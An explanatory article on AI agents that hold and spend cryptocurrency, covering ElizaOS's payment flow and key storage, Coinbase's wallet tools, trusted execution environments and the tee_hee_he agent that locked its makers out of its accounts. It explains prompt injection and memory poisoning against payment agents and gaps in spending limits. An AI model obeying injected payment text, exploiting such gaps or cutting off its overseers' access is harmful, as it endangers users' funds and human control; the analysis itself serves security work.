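# Cryptocurrency wallets controlled by autonomous AI agents

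## What does it mean for an AI agent to control a wallet?

A cryptocurrency wallet is the software and keys that control the funds at an address on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers without a central institution. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. Since 2024, developers have connected agents to wallets, and some agents now hold and spend money without a person approving each payment. Marino and Juels (2025) describe the early growth of this practice in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, published a toolkit on the grounds that "every AI Agent deserves a wallet", and the framework ElizaOS made such agents easy to set up. An agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke token in its wallet until the token's value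 passed a million dollars.

Saying that an AI agent controls a wallet can mean that the program has the secret number that unlocks the money, or only that it is allowed to ask a company to make payments. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens in a payment.

### One payment, from request to confirmation

The documentation of Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase launched on top of Ethereum, gives "Send 10 USDC to vitalik.eth" as a sample request to an agent. The company Circle issues USDC as a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one US dollar. The name vitalik.eth is a readable alias for an address, which is the ledger's equivalent of an account number. An ordinary address comes from a private key, a secret number too large for anyone to guess. Software computes a public key from the private key and the address from the public key. Nobody can feasibly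 reverse the calculation, so an owner can publish the address and keep the private key secret.

The ten dollars are recorded in the USDC smart contract, not in the wallet. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and release them by fixed rules, and this one keeps a table of how much each address owns. A payment is a message to this contract that calls its transfer function with a recipient and an amount. The contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so the amount must be 10,000,000, and an extra zero would send a hundred dollars. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, lists such decimals among the details an agent must get right when planning a transaction.

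The network also charges a fee, which Ethereum users call gas, for the computation a transaction requires. The sender normally pays it in ether, the network's own currency. A wallet with ten USDC and no ether therefore usually cannot be used to pay anyone, although some newer wallet designs let a third party pay the fee.

Next, the wallet software uses the private key to sign the transaction. Anyone can check the signature against the sender's address, but nobody could have produced it without the key. The signature is valid only for this transaction, so the check fails if someone alters the recipient or the amount. It also covers a running counter, so nobody can submit the same payment twice. The signature does not show who used the key or why, so the network cannot distinguish a payment by the owner from one by a thief or a program acting in error.

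The software then submits the signed transaction, which on many networks waits in a public queue. This matters little for a plain transfer, but it can make a trade more expensive because others may see the order and buy ahead of it. The computers that run the network check the signature and the fee and put the transaction into a block. They also run the contract's code, which subtracts ten dollars from one row of the table and adds them to another. If the sender has only five dollars, the contract stops and undoes its changes, but the sender still pays for the computation used. Once the network has settled on the block, the payment is final.

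A bank can often reverse a payment that went to the wrong person, because the bank keeps the ledger and can correct it. On a blockchain, as Marino and Juels explain, each node holds a copy of the full ledger, and once a consensus of nodes has accepted a transaction, nobody has the authority to erase it. The recipient can still choose to send the money back. Stablecoins are a partial exception. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so in response to sanctions requests. A freeze stops the holder from spending the tokens but does not return them to the sender.

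### The model proposes, software executes

A language model produces text, so it cannot sign a transaction itself. It uses the wallet through tool calls, which are structured outputs that make the surrounding software run a named function. The developer lists the available functions and their parameters in the model's input. When asked to make the payment above, the model outputs the name of a function, such as "send-usdc", with a recipient and an amount. An ordinary program reads this output, builds the transaction, has it signed and submits it.

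How much protection this division gives depends on what the software does between the model's output and the transaction. *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that turns the command "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap" into a transaction. According to the survey, such agents often validate the parameters and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. If a developer leaves out these checks, the program executes whatever the model outputs, which can differ between runs on the same input, and a bad call can lose the money in the wallet.

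Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction from its operator. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the material the agent reads (web pages, messages, even data attached to transactions) as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. If the agent has a payment tool, a successful injection produces a tool call that looks like any other.

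### Which systems count as autonomous

Not every bot that deals with money runs this risk to the same degree. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce, define an autonomous financial agent as software that runs on one or more large language models and meets four conditions:

1. It maintains persistent state, including financial assets and means of payment.
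2. It plans and executes financial transactions independently.
3. It operates without a human approving each transaction.
4. It interacts with external systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges and other agents.

The definition excludes advisory agents, which discuss investments but cannot trade, and co-pilots, which need a person's confirmation. It also excludes conventional trading bots, which may move large sums unattended but follow fixed rules. People can exploit those rules, but they cannot change the bot's plan by talking to it.

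Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and humans handle the exceptions. At level 2, it acts on its own within a policy that people review periodically. At level 3, humans set only high-level goals and constraints. The survey mainly concerns levels 2 and 3. The sample payment of ten dollars is a borderline case. The person who typed the request chose the recipient and the amount, so the agent has little to plan, but if no one confirms the tool call, no human has approved the transaction that the software built.

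The definition describes what the agent does but leaves open who else has power over the money. In the same survey, OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, is the example of a design in which the model "directly controls private keys or has delegated signing authority", which are two quite different arrangements.

### Four kinds of control

In the simplest wallet, whoever has the key has complete control and needs no one else's approval. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this arrangement a poor fit for autonomous agents. An agent could generate its own key if prompted, but Base advises developers against this because the key would then be in the conversation history, where logs and intermediary software could expose it. Wallet services keep the key on separate infrastructure, and the agent requests transactions without seeing it. Coinbase, for example, keeps the keys to its agent wallets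 on its own infrastructure. Another method splits the key into shares on several machines, a minimum number of which must cooperate to sign, so the whole key never exists in one place. A developer can also put the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

Control of a wallet depends partly on who can trigger a signature. An agent that has never seen its key cannot leak it, but it can still request a payment, and anyone whose text steers the agent can do so indirectly. The login matters too. Coinbase's agent wallet authenticates its user with a one-time code sent by email, which presumably makes the inbox part of the wallet's security.

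Control also depends on who can change the agent's code or instructions. The operator normally can, and even without access to the key could rewrite the prompt so that the agent pays the operator. Other people may have the same power. The adversaries Algithami considers for such systems include insiders, such as the staff who run the servers, and remote attackers who get in through a plugin or the process that builds and releases the software.

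A wallet automates an agent's payments, so they need no human approval, but the administrator can still turn off the agent's server. Promoters of agent wallets sometimes claim that a program is autonomous if it can earn money and cover its own expenses. Allen and colleagues think this claim conflates two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy" if outsiders cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither kind. If the server is turned off, the funds stay at the address, and they stay there permanently if no one else can use the key.

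How much control an AI agent has over a wallet depends on the design. Algithami sorts designs into five execution patterns by the agent's authority. In the most cautious pattern, the agent only reads the blockchain and reports. With a little more authority, it drafts transactions for a person to sign. With delegated execution, it acts alone within limits enforced by a smart contract, such as a hundred dollars a day to approved recipients until a set date. With autonomous signing, it needs no approval for individual payments. In the last pattern, several agents share the decision, so none can pay alone.

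| | Drafts payments for approval | Signs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the key? | The user, or the user's wallet provider | In a careful design, not the agent: a separate signing service or TEE holds it |
| Who can trigger a signature? | The user, one payment at a time | The agent and anyone who can steer it, within any limits that the signer checks |
| Who can change code or instructions? | The operator; a bad change produces a bad draft | The operator; a bad change can produce a payment |
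| Who can switch it off? | The operator; the user can also refuse to sign | The operator, if there is a switch that halts signing |

The drafting bot is safer only to the extent that its user reads the drafts. According to Algithami, a good system of this kind first simulates the transaction on a copy of the ledger, then shows its effects in plain terms, such as which balances would change and which contracts would gain permission to spend. Even so, a deceived agent may propose a payment to a counterfeit token with a familiar name, and a hurried user may approve it. Approving every small transaction is also tedious, which pushes developers towards giving agents more autonomy.

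For the bot that signs alone, the right-hand column describes good practice, not necessarily common practice. Algithami holds that the agent should never keep a long-lived key in its own memory or files, and that monitoring, rapid revocation and an immediately accessible kill switch are non-negotiable. A blockchain enforces none of this. If a developer leaves the key in a plain file next to the agent's code, the network will still accept the signatures.

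### Why a key and not a bank account

Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their customers, but anyone, including a program, can create a blockchain address without registering. *Can You Trust an AI With Your Crypto?*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, argued in March 2026 that agents cannot satisfy the identity checks banks impose on human account holders. Armstrong has an interest in this argument because Coinbase sells wallets for agents, but he is right about the checks. It doesn't follow that agents need cryptocurrency, because the checks don't stop an agent from spending from an account whose human owner has passed them.

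The other attraction is that software can use a key directly. Signing is a calculation, so it requires no branch, form or business hours. This especially suits very small payments. The web's technical standard has long included a status code, 402, for "Payment Required", but it went largely unused. Allen and colleagues attribute the failure of such micropayments mostly to people's reluctance to decide repeatedly whether a page is worth a few cents. An agent can make that decision quickly under a policy that its user sets once. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase initiated, revives the code. A server responds to a request with its price and payment instructions, and the agent pays, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request.

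Programs can also use centralised financial systems, and Allen and colleagues conclude that the cryptocurrency industry has mostly shown that agent payments on a blockchain are feasible, but has not yet shown with numbers that they are better. Marino and Juels cite products that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard already offer, some of which let agents buy things for consumers over existing payment networks or from ordinary bank accounts. Conventional and blockchain payments also increasingly overlap. Stripe wrote the Machine Payments Protocol with Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, and Mao and colleagues judged it the most operationally mature of the agent payment protocols they compared in early 2026. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* lists Stripe and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, alongside Coinbase among the companies that now offer wallet products for agents.

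## How does ElizaOS turn a model's words into a payment?

ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents. A developer runs it on a computer or a rented server, where it connects a language model to chat services, a database and blockchains. It became known through ai16z, a project that launched on the Solana blockchain in October 2024. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), ai16z set out to create a venture fund with an AI agent as its main decision-maker. The project took the name ElizaOS in January 2025. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same month, describes how the framework works. Shaw Walters, one of the paper's two lead authors, founded Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS.

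### The parts of an agent

ElizaOS's central program, the runtime, receives messages, calls the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Gao and colleagues describe four kinds of component that attach to it. Clients connect the agent to services such as Discord, Telegram and Twitter. An adapter connects the agent to the database that holds its memory. A character file describes the agent's persona, and plugins add other abilities, including blockchain access.

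The character file is a structured text file in which the developer describes the agent's background, traits and conversational style, and selects a model and clients. The descriptions become part of the model's input, so a line such as "never send money to strangers" influences the model but does not stop the software from making such a payment.

Plugins can contain providers, actions and evaluators. A provider is a function that fetches information, such as the time or a wallet balance, and turns it into text for the model. An action is a function that the model may choose to run, for example to transfer tokens, place an order or transcribe a recording. Evaluators build the agent's long-term memory by extracting facts from the conversation and tracking goals.

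Gao and colleagues list "roughness is better" among their design principles, meaning they prefer a simple, slightly incomplete solution to a complete one that is hard to maintain. In a payment function, the missing piece may be a safety check. They acknowledge the financial stakes and call validation and error handling essential, but leave both to whoever writes the action.

### Tracing a payment of 0.01 ETH

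Suppose a user asks an agent on Discord to send 0.01 ETH to an address. ElizaOS's *Developer Guide* contains sample code for such a transfer on Ethereum and other networks that run the same kind of smart contract, called EVM networks after the Ethereum Virtual Machine. The code is an illustration (the guide's example test uses a placeholder address that the code would reject), so the plugin that developers install may contain further checks, but the sample shows which decisions the design gives to the model.

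The Discord client passes the message to the runtime, which stores it. Discord identifies the account that sent the message, but the sample transfer code doesn't check the sender. If only the owner should be able to order payments, the developer has to enforce that elsewhere or rely on the model to refuse everyone else.

Next, the runtime assembles the text the model will read. The sample configuration in the paper sets the conversation length to 32, and the runtime can also retrieve older memories similar in meaning to the current message. The wallet provider adds the balance on each network and the total value in dollars. A background service refreshes these figures once a minute, so the model may read a slightly outdated balance. Ordinary code gathers all of this but does not check whether the messages and memories are true.

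The model then decides whether the user wants a transfer. The runtime offers the transfer action only if the action's validation function passes, and in the sample this function checks only that the settings contain a private key or a wallet's public key. Only the model distinguishes an order to "send 0.01 ETH" from a joke or a hypothetical question containing the same words. Each action also has a list of alternative names, so the runtime can recognise "TRADE_TOKENS" as a request for "EXECUTE_SWAP", but this does not detect cases where the model has misunderstood the user.

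After the model outputs the name of an action, the ElizaOS sample calls the model a second time to get the amount, recipient, token and network. The prompt for this call contains the recent messages and the wallet information. The model fills in four labelled fields, writing "null" for any missing detail. In a group chat, the recent messages may come from several people and contain several addresses, so the model has to pick the right address.

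The code then checks whether the recipient is a valid address, which is its only check on the content of the payment. This catches many typing errors, because the pattern of capital letters in an Ethereum address serves as a checksum. It cannot catch a valid address that belongs to the wrong person. The sample also does not compare the amount with the user's message, so if the model returned 0.1 instead of 0.01, the agent would send ten times too much, provided the wallet held enough.

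Tokens other than ether must be identified by their contract addresses, because a counterfeit can have the same symbol. The sample code first looks for the symbol in a short built-in table of addresses for common tokens such as USDC. If the symbol is not there, the code searches a list from LiFi, a service that finds routes for trades, and takes the first token with a matching symbol. The model supplies only the symbol, so in that case whether the agent sends the intended token or another with the same symbol depends on the quality of LiFi's list.

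The software then converts 0.01 ETH into 10,000,000,000,000,000 wei, the smallest unit of ether, builds the transaction, signs it with the private key and submits it to the network. The model never needs to see the key. The code handles technical failures, such as a balance too small to cover the fee or a transaction counter that the wallet has already used, but it does not block a mistaken payment that is technically valid. The guide recommends simulating expensive operations first, but the sample transfer includes no simulation and no pause for a person to review the transaction.

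ElizaOS's current documentation, *EVM Plugin*, confirms that the plugin by design imposes no spending limits and that "any action the LLM selects will execute". It advises developers to configure the character carefully and to consider a dedicated wallet with limited funds. Only the limited wallet puts a firm ceiling on losses, because careful configuration still depends on the model to avoid mistakes.

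After the transaction is sent, code writes the reply to the user. It inserts the amount, token and recipient that the model extracted, and adds the transaction's hash, an identifier that anyone can look up. The user can therefore spot a wrong amount, but too late to stop the payment. The hash also doesn't prove that the payment succeeded. In the examples in ElizaOS's *Wallet API*, a new transfer has the status "pending", and a separate query reports whether a transaction succeeded.

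Finally, the runtime stores the exchange in the agent's memory, and evaluators may extract facts from it. The runtime can give these records to the model when handling a later request, so an attacker who plants a false record can influence a payment that someone else orders.

### Where the key sits

In a default installation, ElizaOS keeps the private key in readable form on the same machine as the agent. Its guide to the built-in wallet, *Wallet & Crypto*, describes two copies. One is in the running program's environment variables, which are named settings kept in memory. The other is in a configuration file, eliza.json, from which the program reloads the key after a restart.

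The software sets the file's permissions so that only the owner's account on the machine can read it. This keeps out other users but not other programs that the owner runs, and a backup that includes the file also copies the key. The copy in memory has a similar weakness, because any code inside a program can normally read that program's environment variables. Developers install ElizaOS plugins from npm, a public registry of software packages. Unless the developer isolates it, a malicious plugin could read the key and send it to the plugin's author without involving the model. The guide mentions a plan for optional storage in the operating system's password store, which would keep the key out of the plain file.

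Developers can make the exposure worse. The plugin's documentation puts the private key in a secrets block within the settings, and an ElizaOS example places that block in the character configuration. Anyone who shares that configuration without removing the secrets gives away the wallet. The wallet can also export its private keys as plain text over the network. Each export requires a login token and explicit confirmation, and the software logs it as a warning.

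Accidents can destroy a key as well as leak it. Generating a new wallet overwrites the existing key for that kind of blockchain, and the software makes no backup. If the owner has not exported the old key, any funds at the old address are lost for good.

ElizaOS also lets a developer derive the wallet's key inside a trusted execution environment or use a cloud wallet from a provider such as Privy. Either option keeps the key out of the agent's own files. But if the developer has not set up an outside signing service, the command that creates a wallet makes the key locally and saves it to the configuration file.

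### Approval steps in the current version

The framework has changed since the 2025 paper. human.tech's *ElizaOS*, a guide to a third-party wallet plugin, covers version 2 and warns that the plugin interface differs between versions. Even the project's own documentation calls the transfer action "EVM_TRANSFER" on one page and "TRANSFER_TOKEN" on another. More importantly, the current documentation describes several ways to put a check between the model's choice and the signature, and an agent's protection depends on which of these its developer chooses.

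| Route | What signs | Limits | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin action | The agent's own software | None in the plugin | None required |
| Remote signing service | A host program outside the agent's sandbox | By default, 0.1 ETH per transaction, 10 transactions an hour and 50 a day | By default, above 0.01 ETH |
| Wallet interface, user signs | The user's wallet | The user's own | Every transaction |
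| Wallet interface, local key | The server | Trade permissions | A "confirm" field, which software can set |
| Steward, an external policy service | The service | Rules that the operator sets | When a rule holds the transaction |

The remote signing service is for agents that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the key. The agent submits an unsigned transaction, and the service applies nine checks in a fixed order. For example, it rejects repeated requests and transactions to contracts on a blocklist. If a payment needs approval, the service holds it for five minutes by default, and the request fails if nobody responds. A deceived model cannot override these checks, because they are ordinary code and the model has no part in applying them.

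The default limits are less strict than they look. A payment needs approval only if it exceeds 0.01 ETH, so the example payment of exactly 0.01 ETH would go through without approval. An agent could make fifty such payments in a day, 0.5 ETH in total, before the service stopped it. The service also keeps its counts in memory, so a restart presumably resets them.

A larger gap is that the cap and the approval threshold don't limit stablecoin payments, because both apply only to the amount of ether in a transaction. A transfer of 10,000 USDC is a message to the USDC contract and carries no ether, so its value under both rules is zero. Under the rules ElizaOS documents, only the lists of permitted contracts and functions, or the limits on the number of transactions, would restrict such a payment, and an empty list permits everything. An operator can close the gap by filling in the lists or by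 requiring approval for every transaction, a setting that is off by default.

The wallet interface, which other programs use to control the wallet, is more cautious in that the server returns an unsigned transaction for the user to sign unless the request contains the field "confirm: true". The project's recommended production settings also select a mode in which only the user signs. Outside that mode, the field is weak evidence that a person approved the transaction, since a program can set it just as easily. A separate optional label identifies a request as coming from an agent and affects which permissions apply, but the sender supplies that label too.

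### Trust scores for trades

People in cryptocurrency communities constantly recommend tokens to each other, and often to agents. Some already hold the token and want buyers. Gao and colleagues describe a Solana plugin that tries to deal with this by scoring both the token and the person who recommends it. When the model chooses to swap one token for another, the sample code requests a trust score for the trade and abandons the trade if the score is below a minimum. The plugin also calculates how much to buy at each level of conviction (none, low, medium or high).

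The comparison is a check outside the model, which the sample transfer of ether lacks. Its usefulness depends on how hard the score is to manipulate. A recommender could earn a good score with several honest tips before promoting a worthless token, and someone with enough money could make a thinly traded token look healthy for a while. The paper includes no test of how well the scores predict losses. In its sample code, the check applies to swaps, so it would not stop a model from sending the tokens to a stranger.

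### How AgentKit differs

AgentKit, which Coinbase released in November 2024, is a narrower toolkit than ElizaOS. It supplies wallet functions, such as checking a balance or sending a token, and leaves the agent's conversation, memory and personality to whatever framework the developer prefers. The two can overlap, since the ElizaOS paper lists Coinbase plugins for trading, accepting payments and paying many recipients at once.

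The main security difference is where the key is kept. A developer who uses AgentKit with Coinbase's current wallets stores credentials for Coinbase's service on the server instead of the private key. A thief can use stolen credentials to request payments, but the developer can revoke them, whereas a stolen private key works for as long as there is money at the address. The drawback is that the developer depends on Coinbase, which can refuse to sign and has since added its own spending limits.

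### What the developers tested

In the paper's main experiment, Gao and colleagues tested Eliza's general ability on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that are conceptually simple for people but require an AI system to reason, browse the web and use tools. Three identical agents answered each question and voted on the answer. They scored 32.21% on the easiest level, 21.70% on the middle level and 4.36% on the hardest, averaging 19.42%.

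The paper calls this performance moderate. The average was 18.45% for GPTSwarm, an earlier system whose voting method the Eliza team adopted, 29% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 49.33% for a system called Langfun. These averages are not quite comparable. Eliza's is the plain mean of its three levels, but the plain mean of GPT-4o's level scores would be about 27%, so some averages must come from sources that weight the levels differently. The ranking is the same either way. The paper does not name the model behind Eliza's score in this test, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed. These results are from early 2025, and the models that developers can plug into ElizaOS have improved greatly since.

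Newer models would score higher on GAIA, but GAIA does not test payments. The experiment involved no wallet or attacker, so it could not show how often an agent picks the wrong recipient or misreads an amount, or whether a stranger can talk it into a transfer. For blockchain tasks, the paper gives a checklist but no results. A basic agent should be able to create wallets, transfer tokens and use smart contracts, and its developers should have attacked it themselves to find dangerous behaviour. Gao and colleagues call this last requirement paramount but report no such exercise on Eliza. They name three limitations of the framework, none of which concerns the safety of funds: it lacks a system for routine workflows, running many agents is costly, and it supports too few programming languages.

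The paper also compares Eliza with rival blockchain frameworks, using ratings from more than fifty AI researchers and blockchain developers. They rated Eliza above its rivals for functionality, social media, and the number of models and blockchains it supports. The Eliza team collected these ratings itself, and the ratings reflect opinions about features, not how reliably the agents handle money.

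Evidence of adoption is similarly indirect. Gao and colleagues report that the projects building agents on ElizaOS had a combined market value of more than $20 billion on 1 January 2025. That figure is the price of the projects' tokens multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can change without any change in how many agents are running or how much they pay. human.tech calls ElizaOS the largest open-source agent framework for cryptocurrency, but it makes a wallet for ElizaOS agents and benefits if people believe this. Neither claim includes the number of working agents or payments.

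### The fund, the token and the lawsuit

The ai16z token shows how little market value had to do with use. According to *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, an article on the class-action website ClaimDepot, the token peaked on 2 January 2025 at a total market value of more than $2.6 billion. By March its price had fallen by 92%. The name had helped to attract buyers because it imitated a16z, short for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The project also called its agent "Marc AIndreessen" after the firm's co-founder. It rebranded as ElizaOS after the firm demanded a change of name.

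In April 2026, Burwick Law filed a class action on behalf of token buyers in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives the case number as 1:26-cv-3238. The defendants included Walters, Eliza Labs and the ai16z organisation. According to ClaimDepot's summary, the complaint identified at least 3,945 wallet addresses with losses and made six claims, including false advertising, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment.

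Part of the complaint concerned the token's replacement in late 2025, when the project increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion tokens. The plaintiff alleged that the project gave existing holders only 60% of the new tokens and insiders the rest, diluting the holders' share without disclosing this beforehand.

The complaint also alleged that the agent was not autonomous, citing an October 2024 report by the cryptocurrency news outlet Protos that humans were operating it. According to The Block, the plaintiffs claimed that Walters and other insiders controlled what the project had marketed as an AI-managed fund. Whether this is true cannot be determined from the architecture of ElizaOS, because the same runtime can execute a model's choices unattended or make trades that a person has decided on, and the blockchain would record the same kind of signature either way. To establish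 who made the decisions, an investigator would need the agent's logs and evidence of who had access to the server and the key.

The two sides settled, so no court decided the matter. Walters announced in August 2026 that the project had handed over its remaining treasury and other available funds. He called the claim ridiculous but said the project could not afford to fight it. He also said the token was dead and would get no further support or buybacks, and that the foundation behind it was winding down. Walters says he owns the intellectual property and will keep developing the open-source framework, but will never attach a token to it again.

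## How can an agent hold a key that its makers cannot use?

Anyone who can log in to an agent's server can normally copy its private key and spend its money. They can also write the agent's messages themselves. Outsiders cannot tell from the posts and valid signatures whether a program or a person is behind them.

In 2024, Andy Ayrey controlled the money held for Truth Terminal, a bot he had created and that Marino and Juels call Terminal of Truths. The bot's posts on X promoted a token called GOAT, and headlines called the bot a millionaire. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that Ayrey said he controlled the money and planned to transfer the wallet to a legal entity. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* treated the power to sign transactions as something the bot might get later, although the wallet had already received millions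 of dollars' worth of another token, SCOOP. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the bot posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong of Coinbase replied within minutes and offered to help set up a wallet that the bot would control.

Ayrey also said that the bot wrote all its own posts and that he did not inject messages into its prompts. Nobody else could check whether this was true. Nous Research, an AI research group, points out that a person had to copy the bot's output and post it by hand. The group calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. Makers who leave an agent alone cannot prove it, and followers cannot tell if the makers start to interfere. Promising to forget the password does not help, because anyone who has seen it may have kept a copy. The makers therefore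 need a way to create the key without seeing it and to prove that they did so.

### From loaded code to a signed statement

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can let an agent hold a key that its makers cannot use, as long as people trust the hardware's manufacturer. Some TEEs isolate part of a program. Others, such as Intel's TDX, isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they can run an existing agent framework with few changes. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes how this works in dstack, Phala's software for running containers (packaged programs) inside TEEs.

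The process starts with measurement. As the virtual machine starts, each component computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. On TDX, Intel's own module hashes the firmware. The firmware hashes the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and later components do the same for the file system and the agent's container. The processor keeps the results in special registers, which software can extend but not overwrite:

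new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new component's hash)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. A malicious component cannot erase the record of its own loading, because the component before it has already made the entry and each value depends on all the earlier ones.

The agent's program then generates a random private key and computes the public key and address from it. The hardware prevents the server's operating system and its administrator from reading the program's memory, but the key stays hidden from the makers only if the program never outputs it. The hardware would also measure and run a program that emailed the key to its developer, so somebody has to read the code to check that it doesn't reveal the key.

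Next, the program requests a remote attestation, called a quote. It contains the measurements, information about the hardware's configuration and a field that the program can fill in. A wallet program puts its public key there. The hardware signs all of this together, and a chain of certificates links the signature to Intel. If someone replaced the public key in an honest program's quote, the signature would no longer match.

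Finally, an outsider checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published software and reads the source code. If the hashes match and the code has no way to export the key, only that program can sign for the address.

The comparison is difficult because the quote covers the finished program, not the source code that people read. Compiling the same source twice can produce slightly different files, for instance because a file includes the time of the build. Developers can set up a reproducible build, which gives identical files every time, but Zhou and colleagues consider this impractical for many complex applications. dstack can instead fetch and compile the source inside a TEE, so that the quote also covers the build. This shows which source produced the program, but not whether that source is harmless.

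### Keeping the key through a restart

A key that exists only in memory disappears when the machine is turned off, and the money at its address can then no longer be moved. This is a particular concern with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines with no persistent storage, according to AWS. An agent that holds money for a long time needs an encrypted copy of its key or a way to recompute it.

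One method is to seal the key, which means encrypting it with a secret built into the hardware. The encrypted file can be stored on an ordinary disk, but only the TEE on that machine can open it. The key survives a restart but is lost if the processor breaks, and the owner cannot move the agent to another machine. Phala recommends its version of this method for development, testing and agents that run on a single machine.

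Another method is to store the encrypted key outside the enclave and let a service decide which enclave may decrypt it. Amazon's Key Management Service can check a Nitro enclave's attestation before decrypting the key. Trail of Bits warns in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) that connecting an enclave to an outside service creates new opportunities for attack, even if both come from the same provider.

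Phala's main method is a separate key service that itself runs in TEEs. The service holds one root key and computes every application's keys from it. Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, an early draft of the design, give this formula for a key that encrypts stored data:

SealingKey(epoch) = KDF(RootKey, (deployer, application hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same output from the same inputs, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from one application's key to the root key. Changing the epoch, which is a period number, produces a new key. The finished system derives signing keys for applications in a similar way. When an agent moves to a new machine, the service checks the new machine's quote and sends the agent the same key as before.

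Anyone who obtained the root key could compute the key to every wallet in the system. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to store it. In the simpler version, each computer that runs the service has a full copy. The key survives as long as one of them does, but a break-in at any of them exposes it. The other version uses Shamir's secret sharing to split the key into shares held by different computers. A chosen number of them must cooperate to use the key, and any fewer cannot recover it. The operators can replace the shares regularly without changing the root key, so wallet addresses stay the same. If they suspect that the root key has leaked, they have to replace it, which changes every key derived from it. Each agent would then have to move its funds to a new address while its old and new keys both work.

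Restoring the right key does not guarantee that the agent's memory is up to date. Someone who controls the storage could supply an old backup, perhaps from before the agent learned that an address belonged to a thief. The agent's developer has to guard against this. The dstack paper suggests including a counter in the encrypted data and rejecting any backup whose counter is too low.

If the key depends on the agent's exact code, every bug fix gives the agent a new address. If it depends on a lasting identity for the application, the address stays the same, but every approved version of the code can use the key. *Portrait of a TEE*, a post on the forum of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, calls this "a huge attack vector" because a flaw in any version could leak the key. Even without a flaw, makers who can approve a new version on their own can approve one that gives them the key.

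### The tee_hee_he experiment

Nous Research and Teleport, a Flashbots project, launched an agent called tee_hee_he on 29 October 2024. It had an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and it ran in an early version of dstack on a TDX machine. Oasis' *The Agentic Web* calls it the first provably autonomous AI agent in a TEE.

The wallet was easier to secure than the X account, because the program generated the private key inside the TEE and never passed it to an outside service. A person had created the X account and already knew its password, and X would let anyone who controlled the linked email address or phone number reset that password. The program therefore had to take over an existing account and remove every way the makers could regain access.

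The program first opened a browser inside the TEE and asked the makers for the login details of an email account. The makers had chosen Cock.li as the provider because it doesn't require a recovery address and its password form is easy to automate. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself.

It then logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address it had just taken over. It removed any phone number, which someone could have used to reset the password. It disconnected other apps, which might have kept permission to post, and ended all existing sessions in case a maker was still logged in. Lastly, it obtained an access token so that it could post through X's programming interface instead of the browser. From then on, it posted every thirty minutes.

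The program requested its attestation immediately after changing the password, and put the name of the X account in the field it could fill in. Because the code performed the steps in this order, a valid attestation containing the name showed both the program's identity and that the takeover had already happened.

The virtual machine had no administrator login and no server for remote access. The makers could not change the agent or look inside it while it ran, but Nous Research acknowledged that they could still "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine involved. The language model ran elsewhere, and the agent relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, to pass on the model's answers faithfully.

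The makers also built in a time limit. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials to a log that the makers could read, so that they could recover the account or give it to a new AI owner. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), lists technically irreversible transfer as a requirement for true autonomy. tee_hee_he did not meet that standard, because the makers gave up the X account for only a week. The limit was still a reasonable precaution, since a crash could otherwise have locked everyone out of the account for good.

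Nous Research describes the release of account credentials but does not say whether the Ethereum key was also released. If the program never released the key, the makers remained locked out of the wallet after the seventh day, but access to any ether in it depended on one machine continuing to work.

The attestation would have looked the same before and after the deadline, because a quote records a program's state at one moment and its signature remains valid even if a password appears in a log a week later. The makers had announced the seven-day limit, but someone who looked only at the quote would not have known that the proof of exclusive control would expire.

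### What an observer could check

Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* explains how to verify tee_hee_he. An observer first confirms that the quote comes from genuine Intel hardware, then checks that the virtual machine started from the published system image, that this image has no back door, and that it loads only the right program.

The last register in the quote summarises three entries: the root file system, the application and a certificate. Phala published their hashes and a short script that combines them by the formula above. The script's output matches the value in the quote, so anyone can confirm that these are the entries the machine recorded.

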